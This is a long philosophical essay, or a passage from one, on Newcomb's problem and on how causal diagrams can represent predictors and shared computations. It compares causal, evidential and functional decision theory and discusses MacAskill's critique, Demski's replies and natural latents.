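Andy's act is as informative as it was before he introspected. Eells's argument applies the Markov condition to a diagram of physical and psychological causes which, like the physical diagram of the calculators, leaves out what has not yet been calculated. Adding Andy's resulting intention to T would not repair the argument, because he would then have finished deliberating, and the probability of a full box given the act he had rejected would be undefined.

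Andy lacks integrity by Huttegger's standard because his motives don't screen off his act from the prediction, even though only those motives and his decision rule affect his choice. Huttegger could correctly reply that the correlation will be gone by the end of deliberation, when Andy knows what he will do, but by then Andy has nothing left to decide.

Noticing which way he is leaning will not help Andy either, although it helps in cases with an ordinary common cause. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* gives the example of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that supposedly makes people fonder of cats. An agent must decide whether to pet a cat that is known to be healthy. She has a 10% chance of being infected, but an observer who saw her pet the cat would raise the estimate to 20%. Being free of the infection is worth $100 to her, and petting the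 cat is worth $1.

Under CDT, petting the cat is worth $91 and not petting it is worth $90, so she pets it. The advice is right but the figures are too high, because an agent who pets the cat can expect only $81. She might try to correct this by treating her impulse to pet the cat as evidence of infection and calculating again, which gives $81 and $80. If the parasite affects her act only through that impulse, petting the cat then gives her no further evidence about the infection.

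Andy's leaning does not separate his act from the prediction in this way, because the simulation had the same leaning at the same point, noticed it, and went on to reason exactly as Andy will. Suppose that noticing the leaning raises his probability of taking one box from 60% to 90%. The probability that the box is full also rises to 90%, but the box is still certain to be full if he takes only that box and empty if he takes both.

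Neal makes a similar requirement part of the definition of Newcomb's problem. Let B be everything the participant knows, including that she has a headache, leans towards one box, or has just remembered Nozick's arguments for taking two. If R is the predictor's accuracy, then

Pr(prediction correct | one box, B) = Pr(prediction correct | two boxes, B) = R

The noisy brain scan fails this test if the agent knows which way her scanned state leans. If it leans towards one box, the 82% predictor has a 90% chance of being right if she takes one box and only a 10% chance if she takes both. Until she has worked out her choice, a predictor that runs an exact copy passes with R = 1, however much she knows about herself.

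### What the output node represents

Electrical processes in each calculator produce its display. Yudkowsky does not take the diagram to mean that an abstract number lights up a screen in Mongolia, and he does not claim that computations exist apart from physical things. The computation's node organises the observer's uncertainty, which he says "exhibits causelike behavior" because it follows the same rules of dependence and screening off as uncertainty about causes. He adds that fundamental physics has no "calculator" either, yet a diagram with a node for one can still yield good predictions.

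The diagram therefore combines two kinds of uncertainty. The observer may be unsure which physical state a calculator is in, which she can settle by inspecting it. She may also be unsure what the facts she already knows imply, which she can settle only by doing the calculation or looking at someone else's result.

A *logically omniscient* observer knows every logical consequence of her beliefs, so she would have only the first kind of uncertainty and could delete the output node. Janzing and Schölkopf in effect take her point of view because they leave out running time. Their condition therefore gives no reason to add the node once the observer knows the program.

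Someone can intervene on the Mongolian display by taping the number 669168 over it. This deletes the arrows into that display and leaves the Neptunian one unchanged. (An arrow from one display to the other would wrongly imply that the tape might change the Neptunian display.) The node differs from an ordinary cause because nobody can set the product of 678 and 987 to 669168. The expression do(Oₚ = 669168) therefore describes something the observer can suppose while she does not know the answer, not a possible experiment. TDT's advice to an agent relies on suppositions of this kind.

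Standard causal models have a more general difficulty with non-causal relations. In *Causal Models with Constraints* (2023), Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of two kinds of cholesterol and their total, which must equal their sum. A standard model allows interventions that set all three to values that do not add up, so they extend the models with constraints on which combinations of values are allowed.

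A constraint that the two displays must always match would be too strict, since a piece of tape can make them differ. Constraints seem better suited to relations between computations. For example, a diagram might have separate nodes for 678 × 987 and 987 × 678, and no intervention should be able to make their values differ.

### Leaving the common cause unspecified

Someone who dislikes the output node could join the two displays with a two-headed arrow, which marks a common cause without naming it. This arrow serves the same purpose as the dashed line in the dice example and spoils the arithmetic in the same way. It could also lead the observer to look for a hidden physical cause, even though she has already inspected everything. Nor does it show that a single fact explains all the agreement. Ten calculators would need 45 two-headed arrows, one for each pair, but only ten arrows from a single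 output node.

The two-headed arrow is still a reasonable way to record a correlation without explaining it. Ordinary CDT tells Andy to take both boxes under either diagram, because intervening on his act removes its link to the simulation. But a theory that treats the computation's output as the agent's choice needs an output node to set, and a two-headed arrow doesn't have one.

Sjölander does not leave common causes implicit. If two error terms would otherwise be correlated, the model gains an explicit node for whatever they share. In the model of Newcomb's problem, the common causes are the agent's background, such as age and education, and the decision theory she follows:

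- background → decision theory, beliefs, prediction and act
- decision theory → beliefs, prediction and act
- beliefs → act

The arrow from decision theory to prediction represents a predictor that can detect the effects of the agent's theory, perhaps in her eye movements or neural activity. Sjölander compares decision theories by how much people would earn on average if a policy made everyone follow each one. By this measure, CDT does better than EDT only if making everyone follow CDT instead of EDT would raise the probability of a two-box prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one. For prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points.

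In this model, the act and the prediction are independent once an observer knows the agent's background and decision theory. But if she knows both for Andy and hasn't worked out what his theory recommends, she could still learn something about his act from the simulation's choice. The model has no node for what she would learn.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026), on how agents revise their causal models, allows for two sources of uncertainty. An agent may not know which causal model is true, or may not know the values of the variables that the model takes as given. The observer of the calculators has neither kind of uncertainty, because she knows how they work and what state they are in, but she still cannot say which number will appear.

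## Drawing predictions that are not exact copies

Andy's predictor runs a complete copy of him, so the simulation and the original share one output node. Most predictors would do something cheaper. One might reach Andy's answer by a quicker route, another might use a rough model of him that is sometimes wrong, and another might ignore his reasoning and test him for a gene. These methods can produce equally good records, but they call for different diagrams:

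| How the predictor works | Arrows in the diagram |
|---|---|
| A shortcut that provably gives the agent's answer | output of the computation → act and prediction |
| A reliable but fallible model of the agent | output of the computation → act and prediction, with a chance of error in the prediction |
| A gene, a trait or past behaviour | gene or trait → act and prediction |

### Shortcuts that are always right

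Yudkowsky illustrates an exact shortcut with a story about the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. A teacher told the young Gauss to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, which takes 99 additions. Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5050. One way to get this is to pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, which makes 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Barring mistakes, this method always gives the same answer as the long sum.

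A predictor could treat Andy the same way by leaving out any part of his deliberation that provably doesn't affect the result. If Andy always does some mental arithmetic and ignores the answer, the predictor can skip the arithmetic. Yudkowsky represents the full deliberation and the shortcut with a single latent node. If one of them results in one-boxing exactly when the other does, the two results have the same probability, and an observer who knows this should never imagine them differing. The diagram is therefore the same as for an exact simulation.

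The diagram represents the observer's beliefs, so she has to know that the shortcut is exact. Someone who hasn't seen a proof that Gauss's method works has reason to give it a separate node.

### Models that are sometimes wrong

Yudkowsky also imagines a predictor that simulates Andy almost exactly. The real Andy sits in a room with green walls. The predictor runs a million simulations of him in rooms of other colours, and he takes one box in 999 out of every 1,000. So it predicts with 99.9% confidence that the real Andy will also take one box.

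None of these simulations runs exactly the same computation as Andy, because the colour of the walls is one of the inputs. We still expect the same choice, since the colour gives him no reason to prefer either option. This holds only if Andy doesn't know that green marks the real room. If he did, he could take both boxes in the green room and one box in every other room.

Some people might be so undecided that tiny disturbances would change their choice, so 70% of the simulations might go one way and 30% the other. Yudkowsky doubts that this is typical, because people tend to have strong opinions about Newcomb's problem. He would be sceptical, but open to persuasion, if he heard of a human who could predict someone's choice with 90% accuracy after talking to them for an hour.

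A fallible prediction cannot share Andy's output node, because it sometimes differs from his choice. Nor can it have a separate node with no connection to his, since the two would then be independent. Yudkowsky therefore draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction:

- output of Andy's computation → Andy's act → payoff
- output of Andy's computation → prediction → contents of the box → payoff

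An inexact prediction is an ordinary physical node that matches the output with high probability. Yudkowsky and Soares represent the errors with a separate node, which has the value "accurate" 99% of the time and otherwise reverses the prediction. They say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence between prediction and choice but does not eliminate it.

Mathematicians use fallible methods of this kind. The Rabin–Miller test checks whether a number is prime by testing it against randomly chosen "bases". A prime passes every time, while a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the bases, so its chance of passing ten independent trials is less than one in a million. The result depends, with a small chance of error, on whether the number is prime, which is a fixed fact.

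### Which way the arrow points

An arrow from the prediction to the computation would fit the same probabilities, just as either arrow did in Spohn's diagrams. The direction still matters for functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT. Under FDT, the agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her computation, which deletes arrows into that node. If the arrow ran from the prediction to the computation, her choice would make no difference to the prediction, and she would take both boxes.

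Yudkowsky justifies the direction of the arrow by considering changes at each end. If Andy's computation changed, for example because one of its parameters had a different value, the predictor's simulation would change too, but Andy would not change if the predictor changed its simulation.

MacDermott and colleagues draw a similar arrow in what they call a mechanised graph. Each ordinary variable gets a second node for the mechanism that sets its probabilities. The mechanism behind the act is the agent's decision rule, and the mechanism behind the prediction depends on that rule. This dependence explains the correlation between act and prediction without the "predisposition" node of their simpler diagram.

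Yudkowsky's argument depends on what counts as changing the computation. If a surgeon alters Andy's brain after the predictor has finished, Andy may choose differently, but the prediction stays the same. The prediction can change too only if the alteration comes before the predictor builds its model or applies to the computation wherever anyone runs or models it.

MacDermott and colleagues make this distinction for two agents with the same source code. Under a physical notion of causality, changing how the code compiles in one agent does not affect the other, while under a logical notion it changes how the code compiles in both. Yudkowsky's arrow can guide a choice made after the prediction only under the logical notion. A follower of CDT who considers only what physical changes could still achieve has no reason to accept the arrow.

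Yudkowsky calls his reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". He offers the arrow as a practical solution, and says it must be abandoned if it ever leads someone to assign a high probability to a situation she can tell is improbable. But he defends one of its consequences, that a tiny chance of error makes no difference to TDT's advice. He argues that an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ instead of zero should hardly ever change what an agent does.

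### Genes, traits and past behaviour

Suppose the predictor tests the agent for a gene that inclines people towards taking one box or two, a story of the kind that the philosopher John Pollock told and Neal discusses. The gene is an ordinary common cause of the act and the prediction, like the imaginary smoking gene. The prediction does not depend on the output of the agent's present computation, so the test would give the same result even if her reasoning led her to a different choice.

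The diagram has to allow for the possibility that the gene influences her act *through* her reasoning. Yudkowsky imagines a version of the gum case in which people without the gene follow EDT and avoid gum, while carriers follow a different rule and chew it. He gives each rule an output node with an arrow to the act. The gene determines which output the act follows, and it also affects the risk of an abscess. A carrier can suppose that her rule's output for carriers had been to avoid gum. They would then all avoid it, but they would still have the gene.

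Most forecasts of this kind would combine many traits. Neal describes a predictor that groups people by facts such as birthplace, height and whether they have studied philosophy, and records how often each group takes one box. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which only 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always forecasts one box for the smaller group and randomly forecasts one box 13.9% of the time for the larger group, it correctly predicts about 77% of one-boxers and about 77% of two-boxers.

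Past behaviour can also be evidence of a trait. Neal reports a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, mostly in prisoner's dilemma games. No such program existed, but 65% took only one box. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers from those answers. Neal warns that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, because they had chosen the rule using the same 40 people.

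A forecast can correlate with an agent's choice even when the predictor knows nothing specific about her. In Neal's "impersonal" version of the problem, everyone gets the same prediction. The predictor fills every opaque box if most of the population would take one box, and otherwise leaves them all empty. The agent knows that 80% of people choose alike, but not which choice they make. If she has no other information and considers herself typical, she should be 80% confident that the forecast matches whatever she does. Yet one-boxers are never richer than two-boxers, because either everyone finds the million or nobody does.

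### Is every prediction like a gene?

In an online discussion, *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, one commenter imagines an evil predictor that examines Susan as an embryo and works out whether she will smoke. If she will, it gives her a gene that causes cancer and has no other effect. The gene correlates with smoking, as in the usual story, but it no longer influences her choice. The commenter concludes that this is Newcomb's problem and that Susan should not smoke.

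Another commenter argues that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as a case in which a gene influences the decision itself. The commenter reasons that any predictor that doesn't use magic must rely on some property of the agent's earlier state, and that this property causes both her choice and the contents of the box. A third commenter would draw an arrow directly from the choice to the box, arguing that a perfect predictor cannot be fooled.

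The second commenter is right about the physical causes, since even the predictor that copied Andy worked from his state at 7 a.m. But predictors use that state differently. Suppose that before the examination Andy hears a new argument that will change his decision. A predictor that models his deliberation will change its forecast, while one that tests his genes will not. Only the first predictor's forecast needs an arrow from Andy's computation.

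### How accurate the predictor has to be

Under EDT, a predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance to make one-boxing the better choice. Suppose that it is right with the same probability p about one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000. One-boxing is therefore worth more when

2p − 1 > 0.001, or p > 0.5005

If the predictor's accuracy differs between one-boxers and two-boxers, the two accuracies must add up to more than 1.001 for one-boxers to win more on average. Shafir and Tversky's rule, with accuracies of 70% and 71%, would have easily met this condition. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal, who favours two-boxing himself, thinks that many people would still take only one.

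Under FDT, what matters is how far the prediction depends on the agent's computation. Suppose that it does so with probability g, and that it is then always right. Otherwise, the box is full with some probability q that has nothing to do with her computation. The expected values of the two outputs are:

- one box: $1,000,000 × [g + (1 − g)q]
- two boxes: $1,000,000 × (1 − g)q + $1,000

The terms with q are the same in both lines, so one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 × g − $1,000, which is positive when g is above 0.001.

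If the predictor tosses a fair coin whenever its forecast does not depend on her computation, the two thresholds coincide. Its overall accuracy is then g + (1 − g)/2, which equals 0.5005 when g is 0.001. If the predictor uses a gene test instead of the coin, its overall accuracy can be much higher with the same g.

The same calculation covers an agent who doesn't know which method the predictor uses. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that it has a perfect model of her and a 99% chance that it reads a gene. Under FDT, taking one box is worth $9,000 more than taking both. If the model is right only with probability a, the condition becomes

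g × (2a − 1) > 0.001

If the model is right 60% of the time, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff only when g is above 0.005. An agent who follows FDT therefore takes both boxes only if she is nearly certain that the predictor ignores her reasoning. She could be less certain if the prize were smaller. If the opaque box could hold only $10,000, one-boxing against a perfect model would have the higher expected payoff only when g was above 0.1.

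### Two predictors with the same record

Consider two predictors that are each right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. One uses a model of the agent's deliberation, and the other tests for a gene. Half of all people have the one-box version of the gene, and the agent has no information about her own. The expected values are:

| | Model of the agent | Gene test |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, one box | $990,000 | $990,000 |
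| EDT, two boxes | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| FDT, one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| FDT, two boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Under EDT she takes one box in both cases, because her act is equally good evidence about either prediction. Under FDT she takes one box against the model and both boxes against the gene test. The predictors' records are identical, so she has to know, or guess, how each predictor works to tell which choice FDT recommends.

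The figure of $501,000 is too high if she knows that she follows FDT. People who follow FDT take both boxes against the gene test. If the test is also 99% accurate for them, 99% of them must have the two-box version of the gene. The box then has only a 1% chance of being full, so one-boxing is worth $10,000 and two-boxing is worth $11,000. She still takes both boxes and usually leaves with $1,000.

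Neal thinks this weakens the case for FDT. Its supporters point out that followers of FDT get rich in Newcomb's problem while followers of CDT don't, but both would stay poor against a predictor like this one. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately treat predictors and lesions differently. They argue that the agent should smoke because a lesion's tendency to cause cancer does not depend on whether she smokes, even if the two correlate. Someone who accepts that reasoning can hardly object to taking both boxes when the prediction comes from a gene.

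Neal also considers whether FDT might recommend taking one box even when the prediction comes from statistics. If some of the people in the predictor's data used the same decision procedure as the agent and ran the same computation, supposing that the computation had a different output means supposing that they also chose differently. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical" and does not pursue it.

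A statistical forecast can need an arrow from the agent's computation if its data include people who reason exactly as she does. Suppose the predictor observed 1,000 people and fills every box if more than 500 of them took one box, and that 50 of them ran the agent's computation, leaving aside how anyone could establish that. Her output then changes the forecast only if between 451 and 500 of the other 950 people took one box. The probability of such a close result plays the role of g, so under FDT she should take one box if it is above 0.1%.

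### Arrows between computations

So far the prediction has been a physical event. Yudkowsky says that the predictor's computation needs a latent node of its own only if it, too, runs in more than one place. Suppose that two predictors use the same approximate model of Andy, which has a 1% chance of being wrong about him. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong with a probability of 0.01%. Because they run the same program, the true figure is 1%. The diagram needs a node for the program's output:

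- output of Andy's computation → output of the approximate model
- output of the approximate model → first prediction
- output of the approximate model → second prediction

The top arrow now connects two mathematical facts. The two programs and their inputs determine whether the outputs match, so the 1% measures only an observer's uncertainty about whether they do.

Causal diagrams represent relations of this kind badly, and Yudkowsky explains why with a chain of implications. In an ordinary causal chain, such as rain → wetness → slipperiness, someone who knows that it has rained can still learn more about whether the sidewalk is slippery by checking whether it is wet. But if A, B and C are mathematical claims, and A implies B and B implies C, then anyone who knows that A is true and follows the proof already knows that C is true, so checking B adds nothing.

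Implication also gives no clear direction for an arrow. If A implies B, then A is false whenever B is false, so one can reason along the chain either way. The diagram does not represent the work of finding a proof either. Its probabilities make C certain once A is known, but a mathematician who knows A may need years to discover that C follows.

Critics have complained that TDT's diagrams show computations only as uncaused nodes. Arrows run from a computation to displays, simulations and acts, but none runs into it, so the diagram does not show how one computation depends on another. The arrow into the approximate model is an exception that someone has to add by hand.

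The calculator example shows why it is hard to find a general rule for adding such arrows. Suppose 678 × 987 were 669168, which is 18 less than the true product. Since 679 × 987 is larger by exactly 987, perhaps it should be 18 lower too. But the same reasoning applies to 680 × 987 and every later product. Following all the consequences eventually contradicts the rest of arithmetic, but stopping earlier requires a reason for choosing that point.

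An agent faces the same difficulty when she asks which other computations would change if her own had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she already has a graph with the answer. Pearl explained how to find causal arrows by observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no corresponding method for logical dependence. They are not sure that Pearl's framework can accommodate such a method, and they call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. In the meantime, they point out that people can often tell when someone is predicting them and take that into account when they choose.

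## Deciding whether two processes run the same computation

When an output node has arrows to two physical processes, the diagram implies that both run the same computation. This is uncontroversial for Andy and his exact copy, but few real pairs are so alike, and a strict definition of sameness would exclude nearly all of them.

Strictly speaking, two processes with different inputs run different computations even if they use the same algorithm, because a computation includes its inputs and an algorithm does not. Andy in a green room and a simulated Andy in a blue room therefore run two computations. Small differences in code have the same effect. If a programmer inserts a line that adds zero to some number, the simulation becomes a different program, although its output will never change.

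A looser standard counts too many processes as the same computation. Two calculators that multiply different numbers use the same algorithm, but nobody expects their displays to match. We therefore need a way to tell which differences matter. A proof can settle this, as it did for Gauss's shortcut, but nobody has proved that the colour of a wall never affects what a person decides.

### A gene that selects the computation

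Yudkowsky takes the idea of a shared output furthest in a case with no predictor and no copies. This is the chewing-gum problem as Yudkowsky retells it, with non-carriers who follow EDT and carriers whose own rule leads them to chew. Let E be the output of the evidential computation and X the output of the carriers' computation. The diagram is:

- gene → act → abscess
- gene → abscess
- E → act
- X → act

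The act never depends on E and X at the same time:

act = E if the gene is absent, and X if the gene is present

The act depends on X in people who carry the gene and on E in people who don't, a pattern called context-specific independence. The gene has no arrow to E or X, because the output of a fixed computation does not depend on who runs it.

Yudkowsky considers a man called Louie, who may not know whether he has the gene. If Louie learns that he is going to chew gum, he should conclude that he is a carrier. But he learns nothing about his genes by supposing that X had been "avoid gum". If half of all people are carriers, the death rates given earlier imply that Louie's risk of dying is 50% as things are, and would be 55% if carriers avoided gum.

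The evidential argument for avoiding gum is that if Louie avoided it, he would probably lack the gene. Yudkowsky objects that Louie is imagining a change in his own choice while every other carrier keeps chewing. If Louie and the other carriers run the same computation, he is imagining that it gives one output for him and a different one for them. Yudkowsky thinks a follower of CDT makes the same mistake by imagining that Andy takes one box after his simulation took two.

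The carriers in this story are strangers to one another. One, Mary, asks whether chewing gum would be best for Mary, and another, Norman, asks whether it would be best for Norman. Replacing both names with "I" makes the two questions identical. Yudkowsky argues that an observer who had examined both people completely, but had not worked out what either would decide, could infer Mary's decision from Norman's. Mary and Norman therefore share an output node, although neither is a copy of the other. If Mary treats that node as her choice, she is in effect choosing for every carrier who reasons as she does.

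It is hard to say how many people that would be. Norman has different memories from Mary and may dislike the taste of gum. Yudkowsky says that such differences leave the output unchanged "on the appropriate level of abstraction", and suggests that this might be provable for a species that calculated expected utility precisely enough. Nobody could prove it for human beings. The diagram works because the story allows only two ways of reasoning. A real population would have many overlapping ones, and it would not be obvious which of them to count as the same as Mary's.

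Yudkowsky uses the same kind of switch for an agent who is unsure what the predictor does. He adds a variable for whether the predictor's physical state makes it run a computation that matches the agent's. Which computation the predictor runs then becomes an ordinary question about a physical object, provided that its physical state determines the answer.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

The philosopher William MacAskill denies that it does. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country. They are identical except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. For 678 × 987, the ordinary calculator shows 669186 and the foreign one shows −669186.

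If the minus sign means the same thing abroad as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and negates it, so it runs a different algorithm. If people in that country put the sign in front of positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill sees no further fact that could decide between these readings. Which algorithm each physical object runs depends on how somebody interprets its display.

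The same would be true of a predictor that simulates the agent. FDT recommends taking one box if the simulation's inputs and outputs are interpreted so that the simulation runs her algorithm, and two boxes if they are interpreted so that it does not. Since the choice of interpretation is arbitrary, MacAskill concludes that FDT gives no definite advice.

He expects FDT's supporters to look for a theory of when a physical process carries out a computation. Most such theories map physical states to computational ones. Many mappings are usually available, so a single process counts as running many algorithms at once. Some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision algorithm. The agent would then have to suppose a different economy whenever she supposed a different output, and this could change the value of her options for reasons unrelated to the boxes.

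The minus sign proves less than MacAskill wants. Suppose an observer has not yet multiplied 678 by 987. The foreign display depends on the product on one reading and on the product's negative on the other. But she can prove that each of these numbers determines the other, so a single node can represent both, as it did for Gauss's sum and the shortcut. On either reading, she is certain that the foreign calculator will show −669186 if the ordinary one shows 669186.

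A commenter on MacAskill's essay makes the same point about the predictor. The simulation could report its choice as "deux boites" when the agent would say "two boxes". The agent cares about which report leads the predictor to leave the box empty, and reinterpreting the words doesn't change that.

The economy is a harder case. A choice between one box and two is a single bit, so any event with two possible outcomes will match it under one labelling or the other. Someone who picks the mapping afterwards can even match the agent's choice to the weather. A good account of when two processes run the same computation has to allow the relabelled calculator but exclude mappings chosen in this way.

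### Relabelling the inputs and outputs

A version of FDT proposed in 2026 tries to do this without a general theory of computation. It treats two processes as equivalent if one can translate between them. Let f₁ and f₂ be the functions from inputs to outputs that the processes compute. They are equivalent if there is a reversible relabelling r of the inputs and a reversible relabelling s of the outputs such that

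s(f₁(x)) = f₂(r(x)) for every relevant input x

For MacAskill's calculators, r leaves the inputs unchanged and s adds or removes the minus sign. The relabelling can ignore irrelevant detail, such as the colour of a wall, and it does not have to cover every input.

An agent uses an equivalence between two processes only if she can find it, test it and gain from it. She might compare the code of the two programs, or run both on many inputs and look for one where their outputs differ. If she finds no useful equivalence, she falls back on causal decision theory (CDT). She can't treat the economy as equivalent to her deliberation, because nobody can say which economic events correspond to the inputs of her deliberation. A gene isn't equivalent either, since it stays the same whatever arguments she hears.

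This makes the advice definite but dependent on the agent's abilities. Two people facing the same predictor could be right to choose differently, one taking one box and the other taking two, because only one of them could discover the equivalence. Testing is also impossible when nobody can run the other process again, as with a predictor who died long ago.

### Coarse descriptions

A description that treats Andy's green room and the simulation's blue room alike leaves something out, and such coarse descriptions cause trouble in a causal diagram. One suggestion for Newcomb's problem is to separate a coarse version of the act, which records only the number of boxes taken, from the detailed act with all its physical movements. The coarse version can then come before the filling of the box, and the detailed act after it:

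- coarse choice → contents of the box
- coarse choice → detailed act

The suggestion preserves the idea that the choice comes before the box's contents without drawing a loop. But anyone who knows the detailed act can also count the boxes, which adds another node:

- detailed act → number of boxes taken

This last node always has the same value as the coarse choice, so swapping the two would not change any probability. But intervening on the coarse choice changes what is in the box, while intervening on the later count changes nothing. Pearl's diagrams are poor at handling variables that are simply functions of one another, and they provide no rule for deciding which of the two belongs at the top.

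Andy and his simulation raise the same problem. They are interchangeable if both are described as "takes one box", but only the simulation's choice leads the predictor to fill the box, and only Andy's leads to a payment. One can answer that these roles distinguish the two, or add an output node as a cause of both. Either answer relies on knowing how the predictor works, because one cannot tell from the match between the two choices which one the box depends on.

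### Degrees of dependence

MacAskill also argues that FDT gives small differences too much weight. He imagines a series of physical processes, each of which influences both the agent's choice and the contents of the box. The series begins with something like a brain lesion and ends with a full predictor, with each process only slightly more like a predictor than the one before. FDT recommends taking both boxes at the start of the series and one box at the end. Somewhere in between, a tiny physical change must reverse the recommendation, which he finds very implausible.

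Abram Demski, who works on theories of this family, replies in the comments that every theory has such jumps. Demski points out that if one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a very small change can make the first act better. Another commenter compares the jump to a traveller choosing between two hotels, who switches as soon as the other one becomes slightly cheaper.

The reply works if dependence comes in degrees. Let g again be the probability that the prediction depends on the agent's computation. The expected value of one-boxing changes smoothly as g rises. With the usual prizes, the recommendation switches at g = 0.001, where the two options are equally good, so if g is close to that value, it hardly matters which side it is on.

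Demski suggests that even a crude forecast can depend partly on the agent's reasoning. MacAskill had described a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Suppose the agent is a Scot who takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale she read as a child, and that 10% of Scots read the same tale. If she imagines choosing differently, she may have to imagine that those other Scots chose differently too. Whether this would have changed the forecast depends on how close the numbers of one-boxing and two-boxing Scots were.

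But saying that dependence comes in degrees does not explain what the dependence is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that one can be fairly sure of a calculator's answer after seeing another calculator's, but not certain, since a cosmic ray might have struck the circuits or the observer might have misread the display. In both cases, everyone agrees which sum the calculator is computing. The example does not help with a process halfway between a lesion and a predictor, because there people disagree about what the process computes. Degrees of dependence therefore answer the complaint about sudden jumps, but not the argument from the minus sign.

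### The agent's own probabilities

Demski replies to that argument that FDT may not need an objective fact. Bayesians already accept that no objective fact determines which probabilities an agent should start with. The agent's judgements about what would differ if her computation had another output could be subjective in the same way. This fits the output node well because the node already represents an observer's uncertainty.

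The economy is then less of a problem, because an agent who has no reason to think her choice and the economy are correlated treats them as probabilistically independent and draws no arrow between them, even if a clever mapping exists. In 2026, some of FDT's defenders proposed a similar test, under which two programs are relevantly the same if learning the output of one helps someone who has run neither to work out the output of the other. The two calculators pass this test regardless of what the minus sign means.

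But a gene also passes this test. If a gene inclines people towards one box, learning that the agent has it helps an observer predict her choice. FDT is supposed to ignore that correlation. If it used every correlation in the agent's probabilities, she would avoid gum for the reason Yudkowsky rejects, and FDT would become a form of EDT.

Demski concedes that additional indeterminacy makes a theory worse, even if other theories have some. He also calls cases like the economy "one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account". He says he needs a fact about which computation is running anyway, because he thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on it. MacAskill could reply that Demski's need for such a fact is no reason to believe it exists.

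Once an agent has settled which processes share her computation, she must still decide what to suppose is different. A conditional that starts from an impossible supposition, such as a different output for a fixed computation, is a *counterpossible*. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek lists the need for a theory of counterpossibles among FDT's main challenges.

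### Natural latents

Researchers studying latent variables have recently worked in the other direction, starting from the correlation between two observable things and looking for the hidden variable that best accounts for it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions under which two agents with different concepts, such as a human and an AI, can translate a hidden variable in one agent's model into the other's terms. They do not discuss copies or predictors, but their conditions apply to any pair of correlated variables.

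Let X₁ and X₂ be the two observable parts and Λ a latent variable. Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: Pr(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = Pr(X₁ | Λ) · Pr(X₂ | Λ)
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

Mediation is another name for screening off. Redundancy requires that we can recover the latent variable from either part alone. For two distant chunks of a gas at a steady temperature, the temperature approximately meets both conditions. We can measure it from either chunk, and once we know it, knowing the detailed motions in one chunk doesn't help us predict those in the other.

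Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that meets the mediation condition determines every variable that meets the redundancy condition. A variable that screens off the two parts from each other must contain any information that both parts carry. A natural latent meets both conditions, so it is the least informative variable that screens off the two parts. Two natural latents for the same parts determine each other, so they differ only in the labels of their values.

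Now let X₁ be Andy's choice and X₂ his exact copy's. Suppose an observer has not examined either of them or worked out what they will decide. She could consider several candidates for the latent variable:

| Candidate | Screens off one choice from the other | Recoverable from either choice |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the deliberation | yes | yes |
| Output and the colour of Andy's room | yes | no |
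| Andy's physical state at 7 a.m. | no | no |

The physical state fails to screen off the choices because she cannot work out what it leads to. Adding the colour of the room does not affect screening off, but nobody can infer the colour from the choice. Only the output meets both conditions. It would still meet them if the copy were in a room of a different colour, as long as she was certain that the two would choose alike. She would not need to decide whether their computations were strictly the same.

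The conditions also apply when two observers differ over the minus sign. They may disagree about what the foreign calculator computes but agree on the probability of every pair of displays, with one using the product as the latent variable and the other using its negative. Both variables are natural latents, so each observer can translate the other's variable into their own. If a third observer's variable includes the calculators' serial numbers as well as the product, the others can still recover the product from it. Wentworth and Lorell show that only a natural latent is guaranteed to be recoverable from every variable that screens off the two parts.

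### Two noisy copies

Suppose instead that each copy occasionally departs from the output, and that their errors are independent. All four combinations of choices can then occur, and no exact natural latent exists. A variable recoverable from each choice alone would need the same value in all four combinations, so it would be constant and could not screen off the choices from each other.

The output still screens off one choice from the other, but an observer can recover it only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If observing either part leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about the latent variable, then knowing any other variable that screens off the parts exactly leaves at most 2ε. Taking both outputs to be equally likely beforehand gives these figures:

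| Error rate of each copy | How often the copies agree | Uncertainty about the output after seeing one choice | Most that can remain given another screening variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 1% | about 98% | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 10% | 82% | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |

With an error rate of 1%, any two observers who explain the agreement must have nearly the same variable in mind. At 10%, the limit is close to one bit, which is all the initial uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing. The same is true of the noisy brain scan considered earlier, where act and prediction agreed 82% of the time.

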